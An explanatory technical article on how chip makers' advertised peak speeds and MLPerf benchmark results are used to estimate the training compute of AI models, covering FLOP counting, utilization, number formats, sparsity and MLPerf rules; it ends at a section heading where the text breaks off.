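# Vendor hardware benchmarks as inputs to AI compute forecasts

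## From a chip's speed to a compute estimate

Vendor hardware benchmarks are the performance figures that chip makers publish for their own products. For AI chips, the two most widely used are the peak speed on the specification sheet and the results of MLPerf, a suite of timed tests to which chip makers and cloud companies submit their own runs. Researchers outside the AI companies combine these figures with what they know about a training run to estimate the model's training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. Forecasts of AI progress and several laws use training compute as an input.

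Developers could make most of this estimating unnecessary by publishing their compute totals, but few do. Large AI labs usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The report covers a December 4, 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models and that most of those released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, would also help outsiders, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that labs rarely share them.

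### Operations, and why most of them are matrix multiplication

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed. Because the counts are so large, writers use a shorthand in which 8.1e21 means 8.1 × 10²¹.

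AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, called a multiply-add. Chip makers' peak figures generally count this as two FLOP, but some authors and software tools count it as one. Mixing the two conventions is a common mistake and can make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large public database of AI models, counts a multiply-add as two FLOP to match the specification sheets.

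Nearly all the work in training is matrix multiplication. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between one layer and the next. To compute a layer of M units from a layer of N units, the chip multiplies each input by every weight attached to it and adds up the results for each new unit. This takes N × M multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × N × M FLOP.

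Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so a full training step takes roughly three times the compute of a forward pass. For a language model, this comes to about 6 FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

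Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* shows that matrix multiplication dominates the compute used to train the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. In its worked count, one forward pass takes about 3.1e8 FLOP per token. Fully connected layers account for roughly two thirds of that, the final output layer for a fifth, and attention, the part that relates tokens to one another, for the rest. All three consist mainly of matrix multiplications, and Epoch AI treats everything else as negligible. With 25,000 tokens per step, 300,000 steps and the factor of three for training, the total is about 7e18 FLOP.

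### Peak speed and utilization

Because the workload is so uniform, chip makers build AI chips around circuits that do little except multiply matrices. A chip's peak FLOP/s is the speed it would reach if these circuits were all busy on every clock cycle. The maker publishes a separate peak for each number format. FP32 represents each value with 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Formats with fewer bits have a higher peak but represent values less precisely.

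FLOP totals normally don't distinguish between number formats. Epoch AI's current method, described in *Estimation*, counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

Real jobs run below the chip's peak speed for several reasons. The circuits can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, and memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so in data-heavy work the chip often sits idle waiting for data. Large models run across many chips, which have to exchange results over a network that is even slower than memory. Some circuits also sit idle when a matrix's dimensions do not fit the circuits' layout.

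Utilization is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that a job achieves. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% in its own tests of image networks on single GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). For large training runs spread over many chips, it now gives 30–50% as typical. Some recent runs fall below that range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% in steady running.

Such a percentage is useful only with the peak it was measured against. The Beam figure is relative to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the BF16 peak of one version of Nvidia's B300 chip. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, also measures utilization against the BF16 peak. Multiplying a BF16 utilization by an FP8 peak gives a speed that doesn't correspond to any real job.

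### The identity, worked for ImageGPT

These pieces combine into one formula:

**training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization**

Compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is peak FLOP/s per chip and U is utilization. The formula holds by definition, because utilization is whatever fraction makes the two sides equal, so any error in the result comes from an error in an input. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models trained for "sovereign AI", uses this hardware-based formula, which accompanies the EU's AI Act.

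Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that the iGPT-L version "was trained for roughly 2500 V100-days". A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip in use for one day, so the figure is the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. It could mean 2,500 chips for one day or 100 chips for 25 days.

OpenAI did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, on the grounds that a large company training a large model in 2020 would have used the faster option. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 125e12 FLOP/s for the V100 in that format. For utilization Epoch AI would normally have assumed 30–40%, and it chose the bottom of the range because a network has to meet special conditions to get full speed from the V100's matrix circuits. The calculation is then:

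2,500 V100-days × 125e12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.1e21 FLOP

Other assumptions about utilization move the answer in direct proportion.

| Assumed utilization | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4e21 FLOP |
| 0.3 (Epoch AI's choice) | 8.1e21 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 1.35e22 FLOP |
| 1.0 (the chip's peak) | 2.7e22 FLOP |

Raising the assumed utilization rate from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the compute estimate by 2.5, and using the specification sheet's peak speed without adjustment gives more than three times Epoch AI's figure. The assumed number format can matter even more. MedBERT's developers reported training for one week on one V100 but did not state the number format, which Epoch AI says could change the estimate by a factor of four.

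ImageGPT's training compute can also be estimated from the model's size and the number of tokens it processed, as a check on the hardware-based estimate. The ImageGPT paper, *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* by Chen, Radford and colleagues, gives iGPT-L 1,362 million weights and a training run of one million steps with 128 images each. Each image was 1,024 or 2,304 tokens, depending on the resolution. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that makes 1.1e21 or 2.4e21 FLOP. This rule of thumb leaves out attention, which adds at most a quarter at these sequence lengths. The result is 4–11% of what 2,500 V100-days could have delivered at peak, well below the 30% that Epoch AI assumed.

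The discrepancy most likely comes from the V100-days figure. Chen and colleagues tried several learning rates (the setting that controls how far each step changes the weights) one after another, and OpenAI's figure may cover all of those runs. The paper also mentions 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, so the V100-days could be a conversion from different hardware. Either way, OpenAI's rounded figure in a blog post seems to have introduced more error than Nvidia's specification sheet did. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of other models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, compared with roughly three to seven here. Epoch AI prefers to count operations wherever the details allow it, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing utilization.

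### Who supplies each number, and why

Chip makers publish a chip's peak speed. The figure helps sell chips, so they have good reason to feature the highest one they can defend. It is usually accurate as a theoretical maximum, but treating it as a working speed overestimates how much computation the chip does.

MLCommons, an industry group, publishes the MLPerf results, which show how quickly a well-tuned system finishes a fixed task, and so how close to its peak speed a chip can get. The results do not enter the identity directly. MLCommons needs results that buyers can compare, and it also needs companies to keep submitting them, which they do to look good.

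Model developers know how many chips they used and how long the run lasted, but they vary in how much they disclose. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across language model releases, has separate criteria for total compute, run duration and hardware, and a developer who names the chip but not the quantity gets no credit for hardware. Developers usually withhold these details for competitive reasons, but the law now also gives them a stake in the compute total. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models start at 1e25 FLOP, a tenth of the level it had earlier called a starting point. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, IT之家 reported. A company with a model just under a threshold might well prefer a counting method that keeps it there.

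Utilization figures most often come from outside estimators such as Epoch AI. They don't sell chips, and their reputation depends on being roughly right, but they rely on judgment where data is missing. A reply to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, shows how much such estimates can vary. The commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with about 3e26 FLOP of training in FP8, the work of about 50,000 H100 chips. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut the guess to about 25,000 H100s. The new guess used assumptions that were plausible both before and after the statement: BF16 instead of FP8, less training data per weight, and a utilization (here, the rate at which the chips run when the finished model serves users) of perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.6–0.7.

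### What depends on the estimate

Three kinds of work rely on the identity. The most direct is estimating how much compute was used to train a particular model, where an error in any input carries over directly to the estimate. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. For the best grade, "Confident", the true value should be within a factor of three of the estimate 90% of the time. An estimate can get this grade even when utilization is assumed.

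Legal thresholds leave less room for error. The EU's AI Act applies a stricter tier of rules to models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 1e26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets, though the paper calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. Utilization affects the legal outcome only when a model is near a threshold. If a developer's chips could have performed 3e25 FLOP at peak during a run, a utilization of 0.2 gives 6e24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and 0.5 gives 1.5e25, which is above it. The larger Thomson model was far below both thresholds. Its developers estimated 4.6e23 FLOP using utilization they had measured on a smaller model, about 2.2 times what a flat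 30% would have given, and even the peak figure was only 7.1e23.

Forecasters use the identity in reverse. They start from the chips that companies will be able to buy, work out the training runs those chips allow, and infer how capable the resulting models will be. When Epoch AI projected how many models will pass various compute thresholds, for instance, its uncertainty ranges reflected hardware speed per dollar, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. An error that changes over time distorts the forecast growth rate, whereas a constant error has little effect because it inflates the first and last years by the same factor. If utilization fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while a forecaster assumed it stayed at 0.4, the forecast would overstate the growth in training compute over that period by a factor of two.

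How much the gap between a vendor's figure and a chip's working speed matters depends on the gap's size, whether it varies by chip, format or year, and how much error would change the conclusion of an estimate, legal test or forecast.

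## Reading a chip's advertised peak speed

Chip makers calculate a peak speed from the design of the chip, without timing any program. The calculation has three inputs, and anyone who knows them can repeat it:

**peak FLOP/s = processing units × FLOP per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency**

Nvidia calls the processing units on its GPUs streaming multiprocessors. Each one has ordinary cores for general arithmetic and four Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. In the H100, one unit's 128 ordinary cores do 256 FLOP per cycle in FP32, because a multiply-add counts as two, while its Tensor Cores do 4,096 in BF16 or FP16. Since nearly all the work in training is matrix multiplication, the Tensor Core figure is the one to use.

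Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by Nvidia engineers, work the sum for the H100, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s):

132 units × 4,096 FLOP per cycle × 1.83 GHz = 989 TFLOP/s

The clock speed is the easiest input to get wrong. The H100's headline clock is 1.98 GHz, but its Tensor Cores reach only 1.83 GHz in the formats that AI training uses. Putting 1.98 GHz into the formula gives 1,071 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high. The ordinary cores run at 1.98 GHz, and 132 × 256 × 1.98 GHz gives the 67 TFLOP/s that Nvidia lists for FP32. Figures on the same specification sheet can therefore depend on different clock speeds.

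The number of units also varies between versions of a chip. According to an Nvidia whitepaper (2022), the full H100 design has 144 units, but the main server version ships with 132 and the plug-in card with 114. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that makers switch off some units so that they can still sell chips with manufacturing defects. Nvidia's current product page lists a later card, the H100 NVL, whose BF16 peak is 16% below the server version's. A developer who reports training on "H100s" could mean any of these versions.

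For the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the successor to the H100, Pedersen and colleagues get:

148 units × 8,192 FLOP per cycle × 2.062 GHz = 2,500 TFLOP/s

This matches Nvidia's published peak. They found no public figure for the Tensor Core clock on this chip, so they used the headline clock. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), also for SemiAnalysis, describes the same GPU as having 160 units at 1.90 GHz, which comes to 2,490 TFLOP/s. Both sets of inputs reproduce the published number to within half a percent, so a match confirms the peak but not the number of units or the clock.

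The clock in the formula is the boost clock, the highest the chip can reach. A chip slows down when it would otherwise use too much power or get too hot, and large matrix multiplications tend to cause this. Pedersen and colleagues ran a BF16 multiplication of two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices continuously on an H100 and sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock ranged from about 1.20 to 1.56 GHz and averaged 1.35 GHz. At that average, even with every Tensor Core busy on every cycle, the chip could have done only 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its advertised peak.

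Owners also choose how much power their chips may draw. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and that several cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs at reduced power to get more work per watt. Nvidia publishes one peak speed for the chip, whichever setting the owner picks.

### Number formats

The H100's peak speed doubles with each step to a shorter format, from 494.5 TFLOP/s in TF32 (a reduced-precision Nvidia format used in place of FP32) to 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. Blackwell adds NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, and its peak also doubles at each step, from 2.5 PFLOP/s (thousand trillion FLOP per second) in BF16 to 5 in FP8 and 10 in NVFP4.

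A specification sheet may also list two peak speeds for the same number format. In its 2022 whitepaper, Nvidia listed the H100's FP16 peak as 120 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores and 1,000 TFLOP/s on its Tensor Cores. A training estimate that uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of about eight.

Rubin does not follow the pattern of doubling. Its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, according to Nesov's comment in the backslashN thread, and Nvidia's specifications show the same ratio at every scale the company advertises.

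| Format | One Rubin GPU (PFLOP/s) | Rack of 72 GPUs (PFLOP/s) | 100-megawatt site, 40,000 GPUs (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4 | 288 | 160,000 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 1,260 | 700,000 |
| NVFP4, dense | 35 | 2,520 | 1,400,000 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 50 | 3,600 | 2,000,000 |

Nvidia's listed peaks of 17.5 PFLOP/s for FP8 and 4 PFLOP/s for BF16 give a ratio of 4.375. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the Tensor Cores, which do twice as many FP8 and FP4 operations per cycle as Blackwell's but the same number of BF16 and TF32 operations. That should make the ratio exactly 4. With their figures of 224 units and 2.38 GHz, the formula reproduces Nvidia's peaks for FP8 and FP4 but gives 4.37 PFLOP/s for BF16, where Nvidia lists 4. Nvidia may have rounded down, or the chip may run BF16 at a lower clock of about 2.18 GHz. The true ratio is therefore between 4 and 4.4, at least twice that of earlier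 chips.

This makes the number format much more important for runs on Rubin. A Rubin GPU that does 2 PFLOP/s of training work is running at 50% of its BF16 peak or 11% of its FP8 peak. If a developer reports the number of Rubin chips and the length of the run but not the format, the estimate of training compute is uncertain by a factor of more than four, even before accounting for uncertainty about utilization. On an H100, the same omission creates a factor of two. US export rules multiply a chip's speed by the bits per operation to put formats on one scale, but the result is the same across formats only when halving the bits doubles the speed.

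Chu and colleagues read the design as a sign that Nvidia expects most training and inference (running a finished model) to move to FP8 and FP4. Nesov's original guess about the Opus 4 models followed the same reasoning. A high FP8 peak gives developers a reason to use FP8, but it is weak evidence that a particular developer used it.

Comparisons between generations depend on the format too. From Blackwell to Rubin, the peak rises by a factor of 1.6 in BF16 and 3.5 in FP8 and NVFP4. In 2022, Nvidia claimed that the H100 has about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100, by comparing the H100's FP8 peak with the A100's FP16 peak, because the A100 didn't support FP8. When both chips use FP16, the H100's peak is 3.2 times the A100's. A forecaster who uses the highest number on each spec sheet will therefore count the move to shorter formats as growth in hardware speed.

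### Sparse and "effective" speeds

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, twice the peaks worked out above. The doubling comes from a feature called sparsity. The whitepaper lists two peaks for each Tensor Core format and labels the higher one, reached with sparsity, "Effective TFLOPS".

If two out of every four weights in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip them, since multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, and finish in half the time. Nvidia's sparse peak counts the skipped operations as done, while its dense peak counts only the operations the chip carries out. To use the feature on an H100, a developer has to force half of the model's weights to zero in a fixed pattern, which makes the model less accurate. Chu and colleagues write that programmers basically ignored the feature, so the H100's dense peak is the right one for a training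 estimate.

The doubling also makes the H100 page easy to misread. The 989 TFLOP/s in its TF32 row is the sparse TF32 peak, which equals the dense BF16 peak, so a reader looking for the familiar BF16 figure will find the same number beside the wrong format.

Dividing the advertised sparse speed by two gives the dense speed for the H100, but not for every chip. According to Chu and colleagues, Blackwell Ultra has 50% more dense FP4 speed than the original Blackwell and the same sparse speed, so its sparse figure is only about 1.33 times its dense one. On Rubin the ratio is 50 to 35, or 1.43. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, dropped this kind of sparsity from the 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats of its MI355X to save chip area, so halving the peaks for those formats would make the chip look half as fast as it is.

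Unlike earlier chips, Rubin applies sparsity to the intermediate values it computes while running a model, not to the weights. In Nvidia's example, attention, the chip first computes a full set of scores for how strongly each token relates to the others. It then keeps two scores in each group of four and uses only those in the steps that follow. The model doesn't need retraining. How close the chip gets to 50 PFLOP/s depends on how many of the values are zero to begin with, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the feature will work well.

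Ibarra, Shan and Nishball pointed out in July that discarding half the attention scores could well make a model less accurate, and that the first Rubin results from CoreWeave, a cloud company, did not appear to use the feature (*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, 2026). In August, Nvidia showed similar benchmark scores for sparse and dense runs, as reported in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). So far the evidence that the feature preserves accuracy comes from Nvidia. The question matters little for training compute, because Nvidia gives the 50 PFLOP/s figure for inference and 35 PFLOP/s for training.

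In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s as dense. A spreadsheet that still lists that figure as dense overstates Rubin's dense NVFP4 peak by 43%.

Nvidia also uses "effective" speeds for high-precision formats. In a January 2026 comparison of its chips, Nvidia listed Rubin at 200 TFLOP/s for matrix work in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific simulations use, although the chip's dedicated FP64 circuits reach only 33 TFLOP/s. The higher figure, which is marked with an asterisk, comes from software that combines several passes over low-precision Tensor Cores into one high-precision result. Some databases of AI chips record FP32 and FP64 speeds, and Rubin's FP64 entry would differ sixfold depending on which figure was used.

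### One chip, a rack or a whole site

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia presented a slide with the layout of the Rubin GPU and a headline speed of 2 ZFLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. ServeTheHome warned that the figure was for a whole 100-megawatt site. It is one GPU's sparse NVFP4 peak, 50 PFLOP/s, multiplied by 40,000 GPUs. The site's BF16 peak is 12.5 times lower.

The site figure also assumes that every chip can run at peak speed at the same time, which the power supply makes unlikely. Dividing 100 megawatts by 40,000 GPUs gives 2,500 watts each. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts at its higher power setting, which would leave 200 watts for its share of the processors, network and cooling. Nvidia reaches 40,000 GPUs with power-management software that it says fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at energy-efficient settings, with minimal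 impact on workload performance. But a GPU on a reduced power budget will still have trouble holding its boost clock through long matrix multiplications.

The word "GPU" has had more than one meaning. Modern AI chips often consist of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia would start counting each die as a GPU, so that a rack of 72 Rubin packages would become the "NVL144". Nvidia returned to counting packages in December 2025, and the rack is now the NVL72. An estimator who multiplies 144 "GPUs" from an older article by today's peak speed per GPU will get twice the rack's true peak. Nvidia also sells Rubin as a "superchip", a module of two GPUs and one ordinary processor, and lists the module's peak speeds in a separate column.

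AMD's MI250X has the same ambiguity. AMD sells it as one GPU, but it has two dies, each with a BF16 peak of 191.5 TFLOP/s, and software treats each die as a separate device. Researchers who use Frontier, a US government supercomputer built with these chips, often count dies. When they do, a run reported on 32,768 devices used 16,384 MI250Xs.

### How much of the peak a matrix multiplication reaches

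The usual test of a chip's reachable speed is a GEMM (general matrix multiplication). One chip repeatedly multiplies two large matrices, and the tester divides the FLOP required by the time taken. The test leaves out everything else that slows down a training job, such as exchanging data with other chips, so the result is a practical upper limit for training.

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (*Democratizing AI*, 2025) ran this test on two supercomputers that they had used to train language models. They are mostly academics at the University of Maryland and work for neither chip maker. They multiplied square BF16 matrices with sides from 1,024 to 65,536 and recorded the best speed, which came at 32,768. For Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, they took the figure from an Nvidia benchmarking guide instead.

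| Chip (supercomputer) | Advertised BF16 peak | Best GEMM speed | Share of peak | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (Perlmutter) | 312 TFLOP/s | 280 TFLOP/s | 90% | Singh and colleagues |
| AMD MI250X, one die (Frontier) | 191.5 TFLOP/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 65% | Singh and colleagues |
| Nvidia H100 (Alps) | 989 TFLOP/s | 813 TFLOP/s | 82% | Nvidia |

To reach 813 TFLOP/s, the H100 in Nvidia's guide must have run at about 1.50 GHz or higher. The H100 that Pedersen and colleagues tested averaged 1.35 GHz, which limits it to 74% of peak. Nvidia engineers produced both figures, so the difference probably reflects the power and cooling available to each chip. A forecaster estimating the ceiling for an H100 in an unknown data center should assume a clock speed between the two.

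Part of the shortfall comes from padding. A GPU splits a matrix into tiles of fixed size, fills the incomplete tiles at the edges with zeros, and does the arithmetic on the zeros too. Pedersen and colleagues found that this extra work averaged 2–3% for matrices with sides of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, and around 5% for matrices of the same scale with random dimensions. For matrices smaller than 512, it could exceed 50%.

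Software can slow a chip far more than padding does. While training a model with 320 billion weights on Frontier, Singh and colleagues found that one type of matrix multiplication was running at 6% of the MI250X's peak while the others reached 55%. AMD's math library has different routines for matrices stored in different layouts, and PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, had picked a very slow one by default. Their program now times all the routines during the first training step and keeps the fastest. Switching routines made that multiplication nearly eight times as fast and cut the computing time per step from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. A GEMM test therefore measures the chip and its software together, and a result from an old version of AMD's library may understate the hardware's speed.

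Measuring utilization against GEMM speed instead of advertised peak can change which machine looks more efficient. In training runs on 512 devices, Singh and colleagues reached 51% of the advertised peak on Perlmutter and 41% on Frontier, but 56% of GEMM speed on Perlmutter and 63% on Frontier. Training ran closer to GEMM speed on Frontier's AMD chips, but their GEMM speed was a smaller share of their advertised peak. A utilization rate measured against the advertised peak already includes this GEMM shortfall, so an estimator who lowers the peak to GEMM speed and then applies that rate counts the shortfall twice.

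Formats with fewer bits fall further short of their peaks. Pedersen and colleagues timed GEMMs on a GB200 GPU in four formats and compared each speed with TF32. These are their results for matrices with sides of 4,096 or more:

| Format | Speedup over TF32 implied by the specification | Measured speedup | Share of the implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 | 89% |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 | 82% |
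| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 | 76% |

The low-bit formats add overhead. Eight or four bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so the chip also has to load scale factors, each shared by a small block of numbers, along with the data. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that a typical FP8 tile needs three blocks of scale factors and a typical NVFP4 tile needs twelve. This overhead matters less with larger matrices, where the ratios between measured speeds approached the specified ones.

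These ratios leave out TF32's own shortfall from its peak, so the actual shares of peak speed are lower. In a separate 50-minute FP16 test on a GB200, the chip's internal counters recorded roughly 55% of peak. Pedersen and colleagues designed that test to study noise in the counters and did not tune it for speed, so the chip can probably get closer to its peak.

A real model also contains steps that a higher Tensor Core peak does not speed up. Softmax, for example, turns attention scores into proportions and runs on other circuits. Matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the FLOP in a typical transformer layer, but softmax takes a much larger share of the time than of the FLOP. According to Patel and colleagues, softmax on an H100 takes half as many cycles as the matrix multiplication in attention in BF16, and the same number in FP8. If the chip runs the two steps one after the other, switching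 from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak but makes the steps only 1.5 times as fast in total. Programmers can recover some of the loss by overlapping the steps, and Nvidia has since made the softmax circuits faster on Blackwell Ultra and Rubin.

### The peak of a job that mixes formats

Developers who train in FP8 or NVFP4 usually keep some of the work in BF16, where the lower precision would harm the model. Such a job has no single row on the specification sheet. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak for it:

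**effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP in format 1 ÷ peak in format 1 + FLOP in format 2 ÷ peak in format 2 + …)**

Each term in the brackets is the time the chip would need for that part of the work at full speed. The formula therefore divides the total work by the total time, which makes it a harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by FLOP. For an H100 that does half its FLOP in BF16 and half in FP8:

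1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 989 + 0.5 ÷ 1,979) = 1,319 TFLOP/s

The ordinary average of the two peaks is 1,484 TFLOP/s, which is 12.5% too high. It weights the peaks equally, but the chip spends two thirds of its time on the BF16 half of the work.

The slower format lowers the effective peak much more on Rubin. If a developer runs 90% of the FLOP in NVFP4 at 35 PFLOP/s and 10% in BF16 at 4 PFLOP/s, the effective peak is 19.7 PFLOP/s, because the BF16 work takes almost half the time. With an even split between BF16 and FP8, the effective peak is 6.5 PFLOP/s, little more than a third of Rubin's FP8 peak.

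To use the formula, an estimator has to know what share of the FLOP runs in each format, which developers rarely publish. The reasonable approach is to calculate one peak for a mostly low-bit job and another for a BF16 job, then carry both through the estimate. A format with a higher advertised peak may not make the job faster. When one of Nvidia's labs switched a 6,144-GPU training run from mixed formats to BF16 alone, throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant.

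### Checks before using a peak figure

1. Find the exact version of the chip, and work out whether the figure is for a die, a GPU, a superchip, a rack or a site. Divide it down to the same unit that the developer used when counting chips.

2. Take the Tensor Core row, or the equivalent on other makers' chips, for the number format that the training job used. If the developer did not state the format, calculate the result for each plausible one.

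3. Read the footnotes for "sparse", "effective" and "emulation", and use the dense figure. If the sheet gives only a sparse figure, look up the ratio for that chip.

4. Multiply out units, FLOP per cycle and clock. An answer that is off by a factor of two usually points to sparsity or to multiply-adds counted as one operation. The second mistake can be hard to spot on Rubin. Chu and colleagues give its Tensor Core width as 32,768 FP4 multiply-adds per cycle in each unit, and anyone who reads these as FLOP will get 17.5 PFLOP/s, which looks right because it is the chip's FP8 peak.

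5. Check the date. Nvidia's preliminary peaks for the H100 in 2022 were 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 60 in FP32, and the final ones are 989 and 67. Memory speeds, which often limit how much of the peak a job can use, change more. In January 2026 Nvidia advertised up to 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, and its product page now lists 19.2.

6. If a source gives both a speed and a percentage of peak, work backwards to the peak behind the percentage. Singh and colleagues cite a Google training run on 50,944 of its TPU v5e chips that sustained 4,480 PFLOP/s, or 44.67% of peak, which implies a peak of 197 TFLOP/s per chip. Their summary table lists 55,094 chips for the same run, and that would imply 182. Comparing the implied peak with the maker's specification shows which chip count to trust.

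## Reading an MLPerf result

MLPerf Training measures how long a system of a few to several thousand chips takes to train a model to a set quality, whereas a GEMM test times one operation on one chip. The MLPerf score therefore reflects much that a peak figure leaves out, such as data exchange between chips and steps other than matrix multiplication. MLCommons reports scores in minutes, not as a share of peak speed, but it also publishes the logs behind each score, from which outsiders can calculate utilization.

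### What the clock measures

Each task fixes a model, a dataset and a quality target, and the score is the number of minutes a system needs to reach the target. In the Llama 3.1 405B task, for example, the system trains Meta's 405-billion-weight model on web text until its loss on held-out text (its error in predicting the next token) falls to 5.6. A submitter gains little from a shortcut that speeds up the arithmetic but makes the model learn less from each token, because the model then needs more tokens to reach the target.

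The clock starts only after the software has loaded the model and warmed up. In a log that Nvidia published as a guide to its own entries, the set-up took 149 seconds and the timed run took 91. Leaving out the set-up is reasonable for comparing hardware. In a training run of several months, the first set-up hardly matters, but the developer has to repeat it after every restart.

Two runs on the same system rarely need the same number of training samples, so submitters must repeat each task. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, they drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, which leaves an uncertainty of very roughly ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for the others. In early tests of the GPT-OSS 20B task, the standard deviation between runs was about 15% of the mean. MLCommons (2026) brought it below 5%, partly by checking every run against the same 1,024 samples instead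 of reshuffling them each time, but still requires ten runs per system.

A full pretraining run would take too long, so each task covers a small slice of one. Some tasks start from random weights and thus measure the earliest part of training. Others start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model. The 405B task starts from the weights Meta released.

The DeepSeek-V3 task shows why the starting point matters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks ("experts"), so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token. Early in training, the router spreads tokens unevenly, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. MLCommons (2026) found that this phase would have taken up about half of the benchmark, so it trained a released checkpoint for another 50 steps and had submitters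 start from the result. The load is now balanced for more than 98% of the run. This represents most of a long training run fairly, but it leaves out the slow early phase that developers go through when they train from scratch.

### What submitters may change

MLCommons sorts results into two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model as MLCommons' reference program. In the open division, submitters may change the model or how they train it.

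MLCommons also sorts systems by availability. Customers can already buy or rent an "available" system. A "preview" system must become available by about the next round, and MLCommons invalidates its result if the submitter doesn't then match it. A third category covers research and internal systems. Closed-division results on available systems are the best evidence of what a developer could have achieved on a given date.

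Even the closed division allows some tuning. In the GPT-OSS task, submitters choose the batch size (the number of samples processed before each weight update), the learning rate and how gradually the learning rate rises during the warm-up at the start. These settings change how many samples the model needs, so MLCommons limits what a submitter can gain from them. Dell's *MLPerf Training Introduction* describes a checker that compares each entry with the reference program and flags any that learns suspiciously fast. When a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference did with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up to what the expected number of passes would have taken.

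Companies with more chips can also try more settings. To reduce that advantage, MLCommons lets submitters adopt a rival's settings during the review and rerun their own program. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes a related suite for scientific computing that allows this "hyperparameter borrowing" for the same reason. MLCommons also set a minimum batch of 15,360 samples for the DeepSeek-V3 task, close to the largest that DeepSeek used, to prevent record attempts with tiny batches that no developer would use at that scale.

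Results in the open division show how much these settings can matter. In the June 2026 round, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of submitters' own statements. From a baseline of 475 minutes, shortening the warm-up to 150 steps cut the training time to 158 minutes, and using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50. Judged by time alone, the rack would look almost ten times as fast, although HPE had changed only the training settings.

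### Who checks the results

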